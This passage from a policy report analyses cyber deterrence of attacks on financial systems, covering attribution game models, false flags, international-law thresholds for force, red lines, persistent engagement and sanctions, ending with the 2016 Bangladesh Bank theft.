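In principle, a rise in attacks could lead to still more attacks. In many models of crime waves, more crime overstretches the police, which makes crime more rewarding and increases it further, so the same town can settle at either a low or a high crime rate. The attribution game, however, has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies that no player would want to change alone, because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubles its attack rate, each is as suspect relative to the others as before, and slightly more suspect overall because false alarms make up a smaller share of the signals.

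This is mildly reassuring about AI, because a technology that helped every attacker equally would cause more attacks but would not by itself make any attacker harder to blame. However, the model assumes the government has unlimited investigators. Rid and Buchanan found that there were already too many incidents to investigate properly, so the crime-wave mechanism, in which more attacks leave fewer investigators for each one, may also operate.

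The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy emphasized China and Russia. Wolitzky told MIT News, in *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, that retaliating against those two by reflex gives North Korea and Iran "impunity to engage in cyberattacks". The 2019 essay *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, in which the three modellers explain their results to policymakers, recommends concentrating on the most deterrable adversaries, those whose attacks are easy to attribute and who would suffer from retaliation. Once they hold back, there are fewer others who could be blamed for the remaining adversaries' attacks.

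For finance, this suggests giving priority to deterring criminals and market manipulators within reach of the law, even if North Korea steals more. Each gang that stops attacking makes it easier to tell who is behind the remaining attacks. A government that automatically blamed North Korea for every large cryptocurrency theft would have the opposite effect, though the FBI has had money trails as evidence as well as North Korea's reputation.

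### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Some improvements in attribution always help in this model. Fewer false alarms make every remaining signal more convincing. Detecting more attacks also helps if the government can identify the newly detected attackers as well as it could the others.

Other improvements can backfire. In one example, the United States sees a sign pointing to North Korean servers after three-quarters of North Korean attacks, and a quarter of the time when there was no attack. North Korea's gain from an attack is a third of its loss from retaliation, and the United States retaliates only if North Korea is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees the sign.

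American analysts then learn to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. They now have strictly more information, but the old sign is less convincing when the snippet is missing, since a real attack might have contained it. The United States now always retaliates when it finds the snippet, but only a third of the time when it sees the old sign without it. North Korea's attack rate rises from a quarter to a third. If attacks do enough damage, the discovery leaves the United States worse off.

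In a second example, Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks, but when an attack looks Saudi, it can be certain that Saudi Arabia was responsible. Then Iran starts detecting every Israeli attack, and the ones it used to miss look Saudi. The chance that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi drops from 100% to 38%, so Iran stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which then attacks more. Because some of those additional attacks look Israeli, the chance that an apparently Israeli attack is Israeli also falls, from 76% to 62%. Iran stops punishing Israel too, and both countries attack whenever they can.

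AI tools that detect many more intrusions at banks without identifying the intruders could make governments less willing to act on any intrusion. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government would sometimes be better off not detecting attacks that it cannot attribute. That conclusion fits spying better than an attack that alters a bank's records. In their model, the damage is the same whether or not the victim notices, but a bank that notices can stop the changes and restore its records.

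These results also assume that attackers know how good the government's detection is. A government that improves its detection in secret can only gain, but the improvement won't deter attackers who don't know about it. Governments must therefore choose between keeping an improvement secret to catch the next attacker by surprise and revealing it to discourage the attack.

### Whom a false flag imitates

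Baliga and colleagues also let one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate an attacker that is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to copy. Ease of identification matters because forged evidence is most convincing when the real evidence usually identifies the imitated attacker correctly.

Uncertainty about the culprit may help explain American restraint towards China. In the early 2000s hackers stole military data from US networks in a campaign called Titan Rain, which investigators traced to Chinese internet addresses. Washington did not retaliate. China's reputation made Chinese computers an obvious place for other attackers to hide, so Beijing could plausibly deny an attack even when it was guilty.

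In finance, North Korea fits the description best because it steals often and investigators have published detailed accounts of its methods. If AI makes those methods easier to copy, as Balassone and colleagues argue, posing as North Korea will become more attractive. But to pass as North Korea, a thief would also have to launder the money the way it does.

### Promising in advance

After an attack, a government considers only whether retaliation is worthwhile now. It has no reason to count the attacks that a tougher policy would have prevented, because this attack has already happened. A government that can bind itself beforehand, through a published doctrine or standing orders to its commanders, can take those preventable attacks into account. Baliga and colleagues prove that when a government commits itself this way, every attacker attacks less often, or at least no more often.

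However, a government should not promise to be tougher every time. In the paper's example, an attacker's gain is equally likely to be small (a quarter of the harm it would suffer from retaliation) or large (equal to that harm). The government sees either a strong signal or a weak one, and the weak one is equally likely with or without an attack. Without a commitment, the government retaliates half the time after either signal, which is too little to deter anyone.

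The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one, which is just enough to deter the attacker with the small gain. Because there are then fewer real attacks, the chance that a weak signal reflects one falls from 50% to 25%, so the defender is right to ignore it.

In *Cyber War*, Clarke and Knake propose holding governments responsible for any attack that starts on their territory. One argument against this is that a server's location is a weak signal of who attacked, and punishing on that basis would hurt innocent countries more often as deterrence succeeded. In *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga told Kellogg Insight that policymakers "want to be super macho", and recommended holding back when the evidence is noisy.

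In the model, adding a harsher penalty to the government's options never weakens deterrence, but adding a milder one can. A government that is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use the mild penalty where it would otherwise have used the severe one, and attackers will expect that. The government may therefore gain by ruling out token responses in advance. The model leaves out some dangers of harsh penalties, such as setting a precedent that other governments follow. The modellers' essay describes a hypothetical case in which the United States wrongly blames China for an Iranian theft of fighter-jet plans and the exchange ends in a missile strike.

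### Boasting about strength

A government that wants attackers to fear it also has trouble proving what its cyberweapons can do. They rely on flaws that the target does not know about, so demonstrating one reveals what the target needs to fix. Governments mostly have to rely on claims that take no effort to make and that nobody can check, which game theorists call cheap talk.

Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, examine whether a defender's claims about its ability to retaliate can work. In their model, only the defender knows whether that ability is strong or weak. It announces one or the other, the attacker decides what to do, and the defender then sees imperfect evidence and chooses whether to retaliate.

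A defender's announcements about its strength cannot always be honest, because if attackers believed them, a weak defender would gain by lying. Partly honest announcements can still deter attacks if a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one only sometimes does. The claim is then some evidence of strength, because a strong defender is more likely to make it.

The benefit of signalling is modest. In an example in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), an earlier version of the article, it cuts the chance of an attack from 77.2% to 71.5%. This kind of equilibrium also requires fairly good attribution and a weak defender whose retaliation does not hurt much.

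No equilibrium in this game stops attacks altogether. If nobody ever attacked, every apparent attack would be a false alarm, so the defender would never retaliate and attacking would be safe. A binding commitment to retaliate could solve this problem, but the defender cannot make one in this game.

Welburn and colleagues call their strangest result "anti-deterrence". In another worked case, signalling raises the chance of an attack from 26% to 73%, yet the defender's payoff improves slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249. The defender wrongly punishes an innocent party less often, and more of the attacks come when it is strong enough to respond well. But this payoff doesn't count the effects on anyone else. A finance ministry could hardly accept nearly three times as many attacks on a payment system in exchange for more accurate retaliation.

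### When silence is the better choice

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, use a "blame game" to work out when a victim should accuse its attacker and when to keep quiet. An attacker may be invulnerable to blame because the victim has no suitable way to hit back, or because public exposure does the attacker no harm. The victim may or may not know whether its attacker is vulnerable. Blaming a vulnerable attacker benefits the victim, while blaming an invulnerable one makes the victim look weak or invites further attacks. Silence also has drawbacks, such as public anger at a government that does nothing.

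Suppose a victim gains 6 by blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses 10 by blaming an invulnerable one and loses 2 by staying silent. If it cannot tell which type it faces, it should blame the attacker only if the chance that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (10 − 2) ÷ (6 + 10), or 50%. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 5, the threshold drops to 31%. A market crash would cause a lot of public anger, so governments would face the strongest pressure to accuse somebody after the attacks where a mistake could do the most harm.

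Edwards and colleagues apply the game to real cases. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not at first acknowledge the attack, because it had no good way to respond and accusing Israel would have drawn attention to that.

An attacker who is invulnerable to blame always attacks in this game, however good the victim's investigators are. Better attribution rarely helps even against a vulnerable attacker, because it makes blame more certain but no more harmful. Reducing the attacker's gain or increasing the harm from blame does deter attacks. If North Korea is close to invulnerable, the FBI's ability to name it within days will deter it very little, though quick attribution still helps to freeze the stolen money.

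The blame game also offers some support for holding a government responsible for attacks by others. After another group in Gaza fired rockets at Israel in 2008, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for any attack from there. Edwards and colleagues write that Hamas usually restrained the group afterwards. Hamas was vulnerable and could control the people firing the rockets, and nobody doubted where the rockets had come from. A government that shelters a known ransomware gang may also be vulnerable and able to control the gang. But the origin of an online attack is often in doubt, which is why Baliga and colleagues object to holding governments responsible in this way.

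### Where markets differ from the models

None of these models has been tested statistically. The papers illustrate them with well-known incidents, which show that the mechanisms are plausible but not how strong they are. Some of the models' assumptions also fit financial attacks poorly.

Baliga and colleagues assume that a government sure of the culprit would want to punish it. The Stimson Center (2025) considers the will to punish the harder problem, describing effective cyber deterrence as mainly a question of political resolve. Companies can help to identify attackers, but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically, and they may hesitate if their own banks do business with the culprit.

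Punishment is even less certain when allies have to agree on it. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition that decides together whether to retaliate. The attacker goes ahead if the chance of a response is below *B* ÷ (*B* + *C*), where *B* is its gain and *C* the cost of retaliation. With a gain of $10 million and a cost of $30 million, the coalition needs at least a 25% chance of responding to deter the attack. The basic inequality would require 33%, because it assumes the attacker keeps its gain even when punished. Suppose the coalition has seven members, each with an independent 80% chance of voting to respond. It would respond about 97% of the time under majority rule, but only 21% of the time if the vote had to be unanimous, which is too low to deter the attack. Allies who share evidence would vote more alike, making unanimity easier to reach. Requiring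 fewer votes also makes a response more likely, but it increases the risk of punishing an innocent party.

The attribution model allows simultaneous attacks only if their total damage is the sum of the damage from each and the evidence about each is independent. Neither condition holds when several attackers use a flaw in shared software to break into several banks in the same week. Two outages can do more than twice the damage of one, and traces left by one intruder can confuse the investigation of another. The model also assumes that one attacker's gain does not depend on what the others do, but a criminal who bets against bank shares makes more money if a state is already disrupting payments.

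**The model leaves out timing.** It assumes the government receives all its evidence at once and then decides. In practice, evidence improves with time, but a more distant penalty is a weaker threat. Suppose the authorities have a 30% chance of punishing the right party if they act at once, 50% if they wait a year and 70% if they wait three years. With the $30 million penalty and the same discount, the attacker's expected cost is $9 million if they act at once, $11.3 million after one year and $8.9 million after three. Only the one-year threat outweighs a gain of $10 million. Waiting for near-certainty can therefore undermine deterrence, as can acting on a first guess. Acting early also punishes more innocent parties, which raises *q* and weakens the threat further.

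The models count only the attackers' and the defender's gains and losses. In finance, the government that would retaliate is often not the victim. The evidence starts out with a bank, which may keep quiet about an intrusion for fear of frightening its depositors. The government then suffers a detection failure even though the bank's own security staff know what happened. An accusation can also move prices, since investors would expect sanctions or a counter-attack to follow. If the accusation later proved wrong, traders who had sold on the news would have lost money because of the response rather than the attack.

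## Which harms justify a response

Sanctions and counter-attacks do damage of their own, so a government has to decide which attacks are serious enough to warrant them. It can set a threshold, which is the kind or level of harm beyond which it says or implies that it will respond in a given way. The threshold can be based on an attack's effect, its target, the attacker's intent or the accumulation of many attacks. Each choice requires different evidence about who was responsible.

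### Effect, target, intent and accumulation

Under an effect-based threshold, the government responds if the damage exceeds some level, regardless of the attacker's method or motive. But the damage from a financial attack depends on market conditions. A payment outage that would normally be a nuisance could start a bank run when markets are under stress, so neither side knows beforehand whether an attack will exceed the threshold. The government also has to show that there was an attack at all, since faults and misunderstandings can do as much damage.

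A government can decide when to respond based on the target, by putting certain systems off limits, such as a clearing house's ledger, however small the damage. It can then act as soon as it finds an intruder, before anybody loses money. But it should check that the intruder meant to enter that system, because a flaw in shared software can open hundreds of firms at once, and a hacker may not know which ones they have entered.

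Under an intent standard, the government responds to what the attacker was trying to do. This standard is the hardest for investigators to apply, because they must establish the attacker's purpose as well as identity. A spy who wants to read a bank's records and a saboteur who plans to wipe them may install the same program. If an AI agent chose the target by itself, there may be no human intent to find.

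**Accumulation.** The government adds up attacks that would each be too small to justify a response. Suppose it blames one state for ten thefts and is 90% sure about each. If its errors are independent, there is only a 35% chance that it is right about all ten, but a 93% chance that it is right about at least eight. So if eight thefts are enough to justify a response, it does not need to be certain about any particular one. But the errors are not independent if analysts identified the attacker by the same habits each time, because an impostor who copied those habits well could have fooled them in all ten cases.

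### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself against an "armed attack". In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. It told states to judge by an attack's "scale and effects". Most governments now apply this test to hacking by asking whether the harm is comparable to that of a conventional weapon. The United States takes what CCDCOE's *Self-defence* calls an outlier position, that any illegal use of force justifies force in self-defence. (CCDCOE is a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia that collects governments' legal positions.)

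No government has invoked these rules over an attack on a bank or payment system. CCDCOE's *Use of force* notes that, as of 2022, no victim of a non-destructive attack on critical infrastructure had suggested that the attack was a use of force. Hurel and Mott wrote in 2025 that no cyberattack had yet reached that level.

States have other responses to choose from, and they need to know different things about the attacker for each one.

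| Response | Example | When it is lawful | What the victim must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act | Expelling diplomats, many economic sanctions | Always | Nothing, legally |
| Countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful but stops short of force | Disabling the attacker's servers | After another state has broken international law | That this state was responsible |
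| Necessity | Blocking a server in an uninvolved country | In grave and imminent danger, if nothing else will work | The danger, but not the culprit |
| Self-defence | Military or cyber operations | Against an armed attack | Who was responsible, with strong proof |

Necessity is the most useful legal ground for a response when the attacker is unknown, because it depends on the danger rather than on who is responsible. It excuses only emergency measures, though, so it helps a government stop an attack but does little to deter one.

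No treaty sets a standard of proof for countermeasures. On the usual reading of the law, a state that takes them against the wrong country has itself broken the law, even if its mistake was sincere. For self-defence, the Dutch government describes the burden of proof as heavy and requires the attacker's identity to be "sufficiently certain". Germany adds that the victim must explain its decision to the UN Security Council.

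France published one of the fullest positions in September 2019, and CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* reproduces it. France treats a state as responsible for hackers who belong to its organs, act on its instructions or work under its direction or control, but not for a gang the state merely tolerates. If a state fails to stop such a gang, France says it may take countermeasures but not use force. France also says that a government need not publish its evidence when it accuses another state, although doing so makes the accusation more legitimate.

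These rules fit deterrence by punishment badly. A countermeasure may aim to stop the unlawful act and obtain reparation, but not to punish. Self-defence may aim only to end the attack or prevent another one soon. By the time investigators have identified who caused a three-day outage, there may be nothing left to stop. Lawful punishment therefore has to come mostly from sanctions, diplomacy and the criminal courts.

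Allies may not be able to help much either. Delerue counted only six countries (Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland) that clearly support some form of countermeasure by a state that is not the victim. France rejects the idea, so under its reading a small country whose payment system had gone down could not ask a more capable ally to disable the attacker's servers as a countermeasure.

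### Can financial damage count as force?

The case against treating economic harm as force starts with the UN Charter, whose drafters rejected a proposal to extend its ban beyond armed force. Dutch government advisers point out that nobody treats suspending trade or freezing assets as force, however much harm they do. *Cyber Warfare*, a chapter in an international law textbook, accordingly requires catastrophic physical damage, not just severe economic losses. Finland's government adds that the Charter exists to prevent escalation, which is a reason not to widen the circumstances in which states may use armed force against each other.

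A hacker can now stop an essential service without physical damage, which was rarely possible when the UN Charter was adopted in 1945. Sabotage also differs from sanctions, because a government that imposes sanctions refuses to deal with another country, while a saboteur breaks that country's systems. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, reflects disagreement among its experts. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, some of them thought that severe but non-destructive effects on critical infrastructure could amount to an armed attack.

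The table compares governments' answers for an attack that does great financial damage and no physical damage.

| State | Could it be a use of force? | Could it be an armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Possibly | Yes, if the economic damage is "considerable" |
| Netherlands (2019) | The government cannot rule it out | No international consensus |
| Norway (2021) | Possibly, and it names sabotage of the banking system | Possibly, if the attack disables critical functions |
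| Singapore (2021) | Depends on effects, target and other factors | Possibly, after a long outage of critical infrastructure |
| Italy (2021) | Controversial, but there is a case for it | Possibly, if it disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Denmark (2023) | Cannot be ruled out | Its examples all involve injury or physical damage |
| United Kingdom (2018, 2021) | Only if the effects resemble those of physical force | Requires death and destruction on that scale |
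| United States (2021) | Looks at death, injury and destruction | The same test |

Denmark gives the example closest to this subject, an operation that makes a state's financial system malfunction and causes significant economic damage. France goes furthest, but its example of an armed attack is a failure of critical infrastructure that could paralyse much of the country, cause technological or ecological disasters and claim many victims. A purely financial attack would probably not resemble that. The United States and Britain have the most important financial centres, but their published tests for force give the least support for treating such attacks as force.

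Britain relies on a different rule, the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a speech she gave as attorney general, Braverman (2022) argued that covert operations would break this rule if they coercively disrupted a state's ability to conduct monetary policy, or the systems that support lending, saving and insurance across the economy. This is the clearest legal line for finance that a major government has drawn, and crossing it permits countermeasures. But the operation has to be coercive, meaning that it takes away the state's control over matters it is entitled to decide, so a theft from one exchange would probably not qualify.

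France regards any effect that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means as a breach of sovereignty, which can justify countermeasures. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. A theft by another government's hackers could therefore justify countermeasures by France but not by Britain.

The NATO countries agree more about small attacks that add up. Since 2021 the alliance has held that significant malicious cyber activity might, in certain circumstances, add up to an armed attack, which could lead it to invoke Article 5, its promise of collective defence. France and Singapore have adopted similar positions, but both require the attacks to come from one party or from several acting together. Five gangs that separately exploited the same flaw in banking software would not meet that condition, even if their combined damage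 were enormous.

NATO has published no figure or list of criteria for when a cyberattack would trigger Article 5, and its members would decide case by case. Albania considered invoking Article 5 after an Iranian cyberattack in 2022, according to a report that Hurel and Mott cite. It cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead, the first country to do so over a cyberattack. By early 2026, 27 of the 32 allies had stated a position on how international law applies to cyber operations, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Many of the 27 would take economic harm into account.

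### Norms for the financial system

Governments have also agreed on voluntary standards of behaviour, called norms. In 2015 a UN group of experts, whose report the General Assembly endorsed, recommended that no state intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public. The text applies only to activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so governments that disagree about the law can also disagree about the norm. Each state also decides which of its infrastructure is critical.

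In March 2017, at Baden-Baden in Germany, G20 finance ministers warned that malicious use of information technology could disrupt financial services and endanger financial stability. They promised to promote the resilience of their own institutions, without promising to refrain from attacking one another's.

Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed such a promise the same month. States would agree not to conduct or knowingly support activity that intentionally manipulates the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms. They would also have to respond promptly to requests for help when such activity came from their territory or their citizens. The norm specifies both a target and a kind of act, and it leaves governments free to spy on banks, a practice they would be unlikely to give up.

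States that use the system have reasons to keep this promise. Banks hold claims on one another across borders, so false entries in one country's clearing house would leave foreign members unsure what they own. In 2009 The New York Times reported that American officials had considered a cyberattack to cripple Iraq's financial system before the 2003 invasion. They dropped the idea, partly because they feared the damage would spread to Europe and perhaps the United States.

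Some states have less to lose if the financial system is disrupted. North Korea is outside the G20 and the main international banking networks, and it earns money by hacking financial institutions. Russia has less at stake than it did in 2017, because Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves in 2022 and cut many of its banks off from SWIFT, the main payment messaging network.

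Even in 2017 Russia's stake in the system did not prevent NotPetya, which hit Ukraine's financial institutions among others about three months after Russia joined the Baden-Baden statement. Such attacks are not confined to the West's adversaries either. In June 2025 Predatory Sparrow, a group that Hurel and Mott describe as linked to Israel, claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. It also drained about $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange into addresses nobody could use. Attackers have shown the most restraint where damage would spread to their own economies, and a written norm would probably not extend that restraint much further.

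A norm may still make punishment easier, because allies who have already agreed that an act is unacceptable have less to argue about after it happens. But countermeasures are lawful only in response to a breach of binding law, so breaking a voluntary norm does not in itself permit them.

### Red lines and deliberate ambiguity

Governments that want to deter an attack can declare exactly what would provoke a response, or leave attackers to guess. Those who favour ambiguity argue that a declared line shows attackers how far they can safely go. They also want governments to keep their options open in case retaliating turns out to be unwise. Siebens and Pytlak reply that ambiguity encourages attackers to probe until something provokes a response, and that it does little to deter any specific act.

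Suppose a government sets the line for punishing thefts at $1 billion, and a thief could steal up to $2 billion. Crossing the line brings punishment with an expected cost (*p* × *C*) of $3 billion. If the government declares the line, the thief takes slightly less than $1 billion and goes unpunished. If the thief knows only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $2 billion, each extra dollar stolen adds $1.50 to the expected punishment, so the thief steals nothing.

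If the expected punishment falls by half to $1.5 billion, the thief still stops just short of $1 billion when the line is declared, because taking the full $2 billion would leave only $0.5 billion after the expected punishment. With a hidden line, each extra dollar stolen adds only 75 cents of expected punishment, so the thief takes everything. Ambiguity therefore deters better than a declared line when the expected punishment is large, but worse when it is small. Poor attribution lowers the expected punishment, so the case for ambiguity is weaker for attacks that are harder to trace.

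Declared lines can encourage false-flag attacks when the culprit is uncertain. If a government has announced that it will retaliate for any attack on its clearing house, someone who wants to harm its rival has a reason to attack the clearing house and plant clues that implicate the rival. The government can reduce this risk by announcing that it will retaliate only if the evidence against the culprit is strong. It can also define the forbidden act precisely but leave the punishment vague, so that attackers know the limit and the government isn't committed to a response that might turn out to be foolish.

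Hurel and Mott want governments to signal red lines more credibly while keeping enough ambiguity to judge cases individually. Siebens and Pytlak favour more clarity, and think that treaties and domestic laws make the most believable commitments because breaking them in public is awkward. Governments have mostly stayed vague. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre defines a Category 1 incident, its most serious, as one that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. But the definition is for sorting incidents and does not commit the government to retaliate.

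Political circumstances can matter more than the size of the harm. Costa Rica declared a national emergency after the Conti ransomware gang attacked its government in 2022, but never officially linked Conti to Russia. Albania, already on bad terms with Iran, broke off relations over a cyberattack it suffered.

### Persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American strategists, think this debate misses most of what happens. They observe that states' networks are always in contact, so each side constantly looks for openings in the other's. Attackers deliberately stay below the level of armed conflict because they can gain a great deal there without provoking a war. Fischerkeller and Harknett call this tacit understanding "agreed competition". In their view, threats still deter the gravest attacks, but no threshold will stop rivals below that level, and a defender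 that waits for one to be crossed lets small losses add up to a strategic defeat.

Their alternative is persistent engagement, the doctrine of continually disrupting adversaries in their own networks. The US Defense Department adopted it in 2018. In May 2025 Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, described the American aim as constraining opponents' options before they act. Britain announced a new command for cyber and electromagnetic operations that year, and Japan and South Korea have declared more active postures. Persistent engagement requires less precise attribution, since an operator who takes down a gang's server needs to know that the server is hostile but not whether a government is behind it.

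Critics accept much of this description but doubt the remedy. Siebens and Pytlak point out that breaking into a rival's network for defence looks the same as doing so to prepare an attack, so both sides may become less secure. They also think the harm from supposedly tolerable competition is already too high. Hurel and Mott find that persistent engagement can create friction and perhaps unspoken rules, but is not a credible deterrent by itself. They prefer long campaigns that combine it with diplomacy, sanctions and other tools. The US Congress also still pursues deterrence. A draft of the 2026 defence bill directed the Pentagon to write a strategy for credibly deterring cyberattacks, especially on infrastructure the military depends on.

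Allies also disagree about when a response is legal, which matters because hackers often rent servers in third countries. According to Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, the State Department's legal adviser argued in 2016 that a remote operation with little or no effect does not automatically break international law. France takes a much stricter view of sovereignty, so an American operation that disabled a thief's server in Paris might breach French sovereignty even if it protected a French bank.

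AI may undermine the assumption that most attacks stay small. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyberattacks have lacked strategic weight because people could not find targets, write tools and sustain campaigns quickly enough. It proposes comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If attackers disable ten banks a day and engineers can restore only eight, the number out of action grows by two a day, even though the damage to each is temporary. This matters legally because France treats limited or reversible effects as a reason not to call something an armed attack. The argument is still mainly conceptual, and nobody has yet run a campaign like this against banks.

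### Four cases

The table applies each kind of threshold to four hypothetical cases: a false report moves share prices for ten minutes, a thief takes several billion dollars, a payment system stops for three days, and an intruder corrupts a clearing house's records.

| Case | Effect | Target | Intent | Accumulation | Most believable threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute price drop | Not crossed | Not crossed | Hard to prove | Only if repeated often | Prosecution |
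| Multibillion theft | Probably not crossed | Depends whose money it was | Profit, not coercion | Crossed, if one thief keeps stealing | Freezing the money, sanctions |
| Three-day payment outage | Crossed for some states | Crossed | Unclear | Not needed | Sanctions, or countermeasures while it continues |
| Corrupted clearing records | Not crossed until somebody notices | Crossed at the first false entry | Sabotage or fraud | Adds little | Severe sanctions, if investigators can name the culprit |

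The price drop looks enormous if a government counts the market value briefly lost, as the 2013 tweet showed. But in that case the value came back, and the hackers had broken into a news agency, not a bank. Even Norway's broad test, which mentions widespread economic effects and destabilisation, would be hard to apply to a ten-minute drop. Nobody would believe a threat of military retaliation for it. A threat of prison is believable to a trader who bet on the fall and has an account in the victim's country, but much less so to a hacker in a country that will not extradite.

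The tests give the most divergent results for the theft. The roughly $6.3 billion stolen from Binance in October 2026 equals only about 0.2% of a year's output in an economy the size of France's. A theft from a central bank's reserves would cross many governments' target thresholds, while one from a cryptocurrency exchange might cross none. The theft also fails a test of coercive intent, because the thief's motive is money. The strongest grounds for acting are cumulative, since North Korean hackers have stolen billions in successive years. Investigators can link the thefts through the money, which governments can also try to freeze. Even so, the total is far short of anything that states have called an armed attack, so a threat of force over theft would be hard to believe.

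**The payment outage** would divide governments most. Norway and Denmark might call it a use of force, while the American and British tests would require something closer to physical destruction. Singapore's example of an armed attack involves a "sustained and long-term" outage, which three days probably isn't. Britain could more easily call it a prohibited intervention if a state had caused it to put pressure on the government. If a ransomware gang had caused it for money, it might be an ordinary crime. The government would first have to rule out a technical fault and identify a sponsor, and by then payments would probably be working again. Sanctions are therefore the most believable response. Force would become believable only if people died, for example because hospitals could not buy supplies.

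The case of the corrupted records shows the weakness of judging an attack by its effect. The measured harm could be zero for weeks, then exceed that of the other three cases once the corruption is discovered. A threshold based on the target avoids this wait, because the first deliberate false entry crosses it. Intent is also easier to infer here than after an ordinary intrusion, since a spy has no need to alter the records. But wartime law may not protect the records, because governments disagree about whether data counts as a protected object, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026).

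An attack on a clearing house is the best candidate for a declared red line, because the act is easy to define and most governments would suffer from it. But the threatened response is hardest to carry out in this case, because such an attack may leave no money trail and go unnoticed for months. A penalty that the attacker values at $20 billion deters no more at a one-in-twenty chance than a $2 billion penalty at even odds. For a state that depends on the clearing house, the damage to its own banks may be a stronger deterrent than either penalty. A state outside the system has no such losses to fear, so it will be deterred only if it believes investigators will identify it.

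## What sanctions, indictments and seizures have achieved

Since 2016, investigators have traced a series of large thefts to North Korea, and the thefts have grown. Governments usually respond to financial attacks with sanctions, criminal charges and seizures of money or servers. These penalties can deter, by persuading someone not to attempt the next attack, or disrupt, by making an attack fail or bring in less money, whatever the attacker thinks of the penalty. Governments also use them to signal to allies, banks and other attackers what they will not accept. Much of the disagreement over whether sanctions work arises because people have different aims in mind.

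### From evidence to a frozen account

President Obama signed Executive Order 13694, the first US sanctions programme aimed specifically at hacking, on 1 April 2015. It covers hacking from abroad that significantly threatens national security, foreign policy, or the country's "economic health or financial stability". The hacking must also have a purpose or effect listed in the order, such as disrupting a network, compromising critical infrastructure or stealing a large sum. People who materially helped the hackers can also be sanctioned.

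The Treasury's sanctions office assembles a file, which can include secret intelligence, and the Treasury secretary decides whether to impose sanctions after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of state. The office needs only reason to believe that someone meets the criteria, which is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. If the person sues, judges mostly ask whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence in the file. Officials can therefore sanction people whom no American court will try, but the risk of naming the wrong person is higher.

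Designation means adding a person, group or, since 2018, a cryptocurrency address to the sanctions list. American banks check their customers and payments against the list, freeze anything that belongs to a listed person and report it to the Treasury. A company can face a fine even if it did not know whom it was dealing with. Frozen money still belongs to its owner, so prosecutors who want to take it permanently must ask a court for forfeiture.

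A hacker in Pyongyang probably has no American bank account to freeze, so much of the pressure falls on the companies that move the money. Since 2017 the Treasury has been able to cut a foreign bank off from the American banking system for knowingly handling significant North Korean transactions, and few international banks could operate without dollars. Cryptocurrency exchanges face similar pressure. In 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, so it and its rivals have a strong reason to freeze coins when the FBI asks.

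The EU created its own sanctions regime for cyberattacks in May 2019. It covers attacks from outside the EU that have, or could have had, a significant effect, including attacks on banking and financial market infrastructure. A listing freezes assets and bars entry to the EU. Every member government has to agree to it. The EU's courts expect at least one of the stated reasons to rest on solid facts, so governments that want to protect their intelligence sources may struggle to defend a listing. The first listings, in July 2020, included Chosun Expo, a North Korean company, partly for its role in a theft from Bangladesh's central bank more than four years earlier.

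People on a sanctions list can ask for removal or go to court. In August 2022 the Treasury listed Tornado Cash, the service that obscures where coins came from, because North Korean hackers and others had laundered money through it. Its use fell sharply but later partly recovered, since its core software runs on a blockchain and nobody can switch it off. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that this software was not property the Treasury could block, and the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025. Nineteen months later, the main operator in the Binance theft received withdrawals from Tornado Cash while preparing the attack.

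### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On 4 February 2016, hackers used Bangladesh Bank's connection to SWIFT, the payment messaging network, to ask the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for $951 million of Bangladesh's money. They sent 35 orders as the Bangladeshi weekend began, and their malware stopped the printer that would have shown staff the confirmations. The New York Fed paid five of the orders, totalling $101 million, before it blocked the rest.

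By luck, American sanctions on Iran helped stop another country from stealing about $850 million. The payment orders named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping business on the Iran sanctions list.

Of the money that left, $20 million went to Sri Lanka, and Bangladesh got it back after a misspelt name prompted a bank to query the payment. The other $81 million went to the Jupiter Street branch and mostly on to casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover. A casino operator later returned about $15 million.

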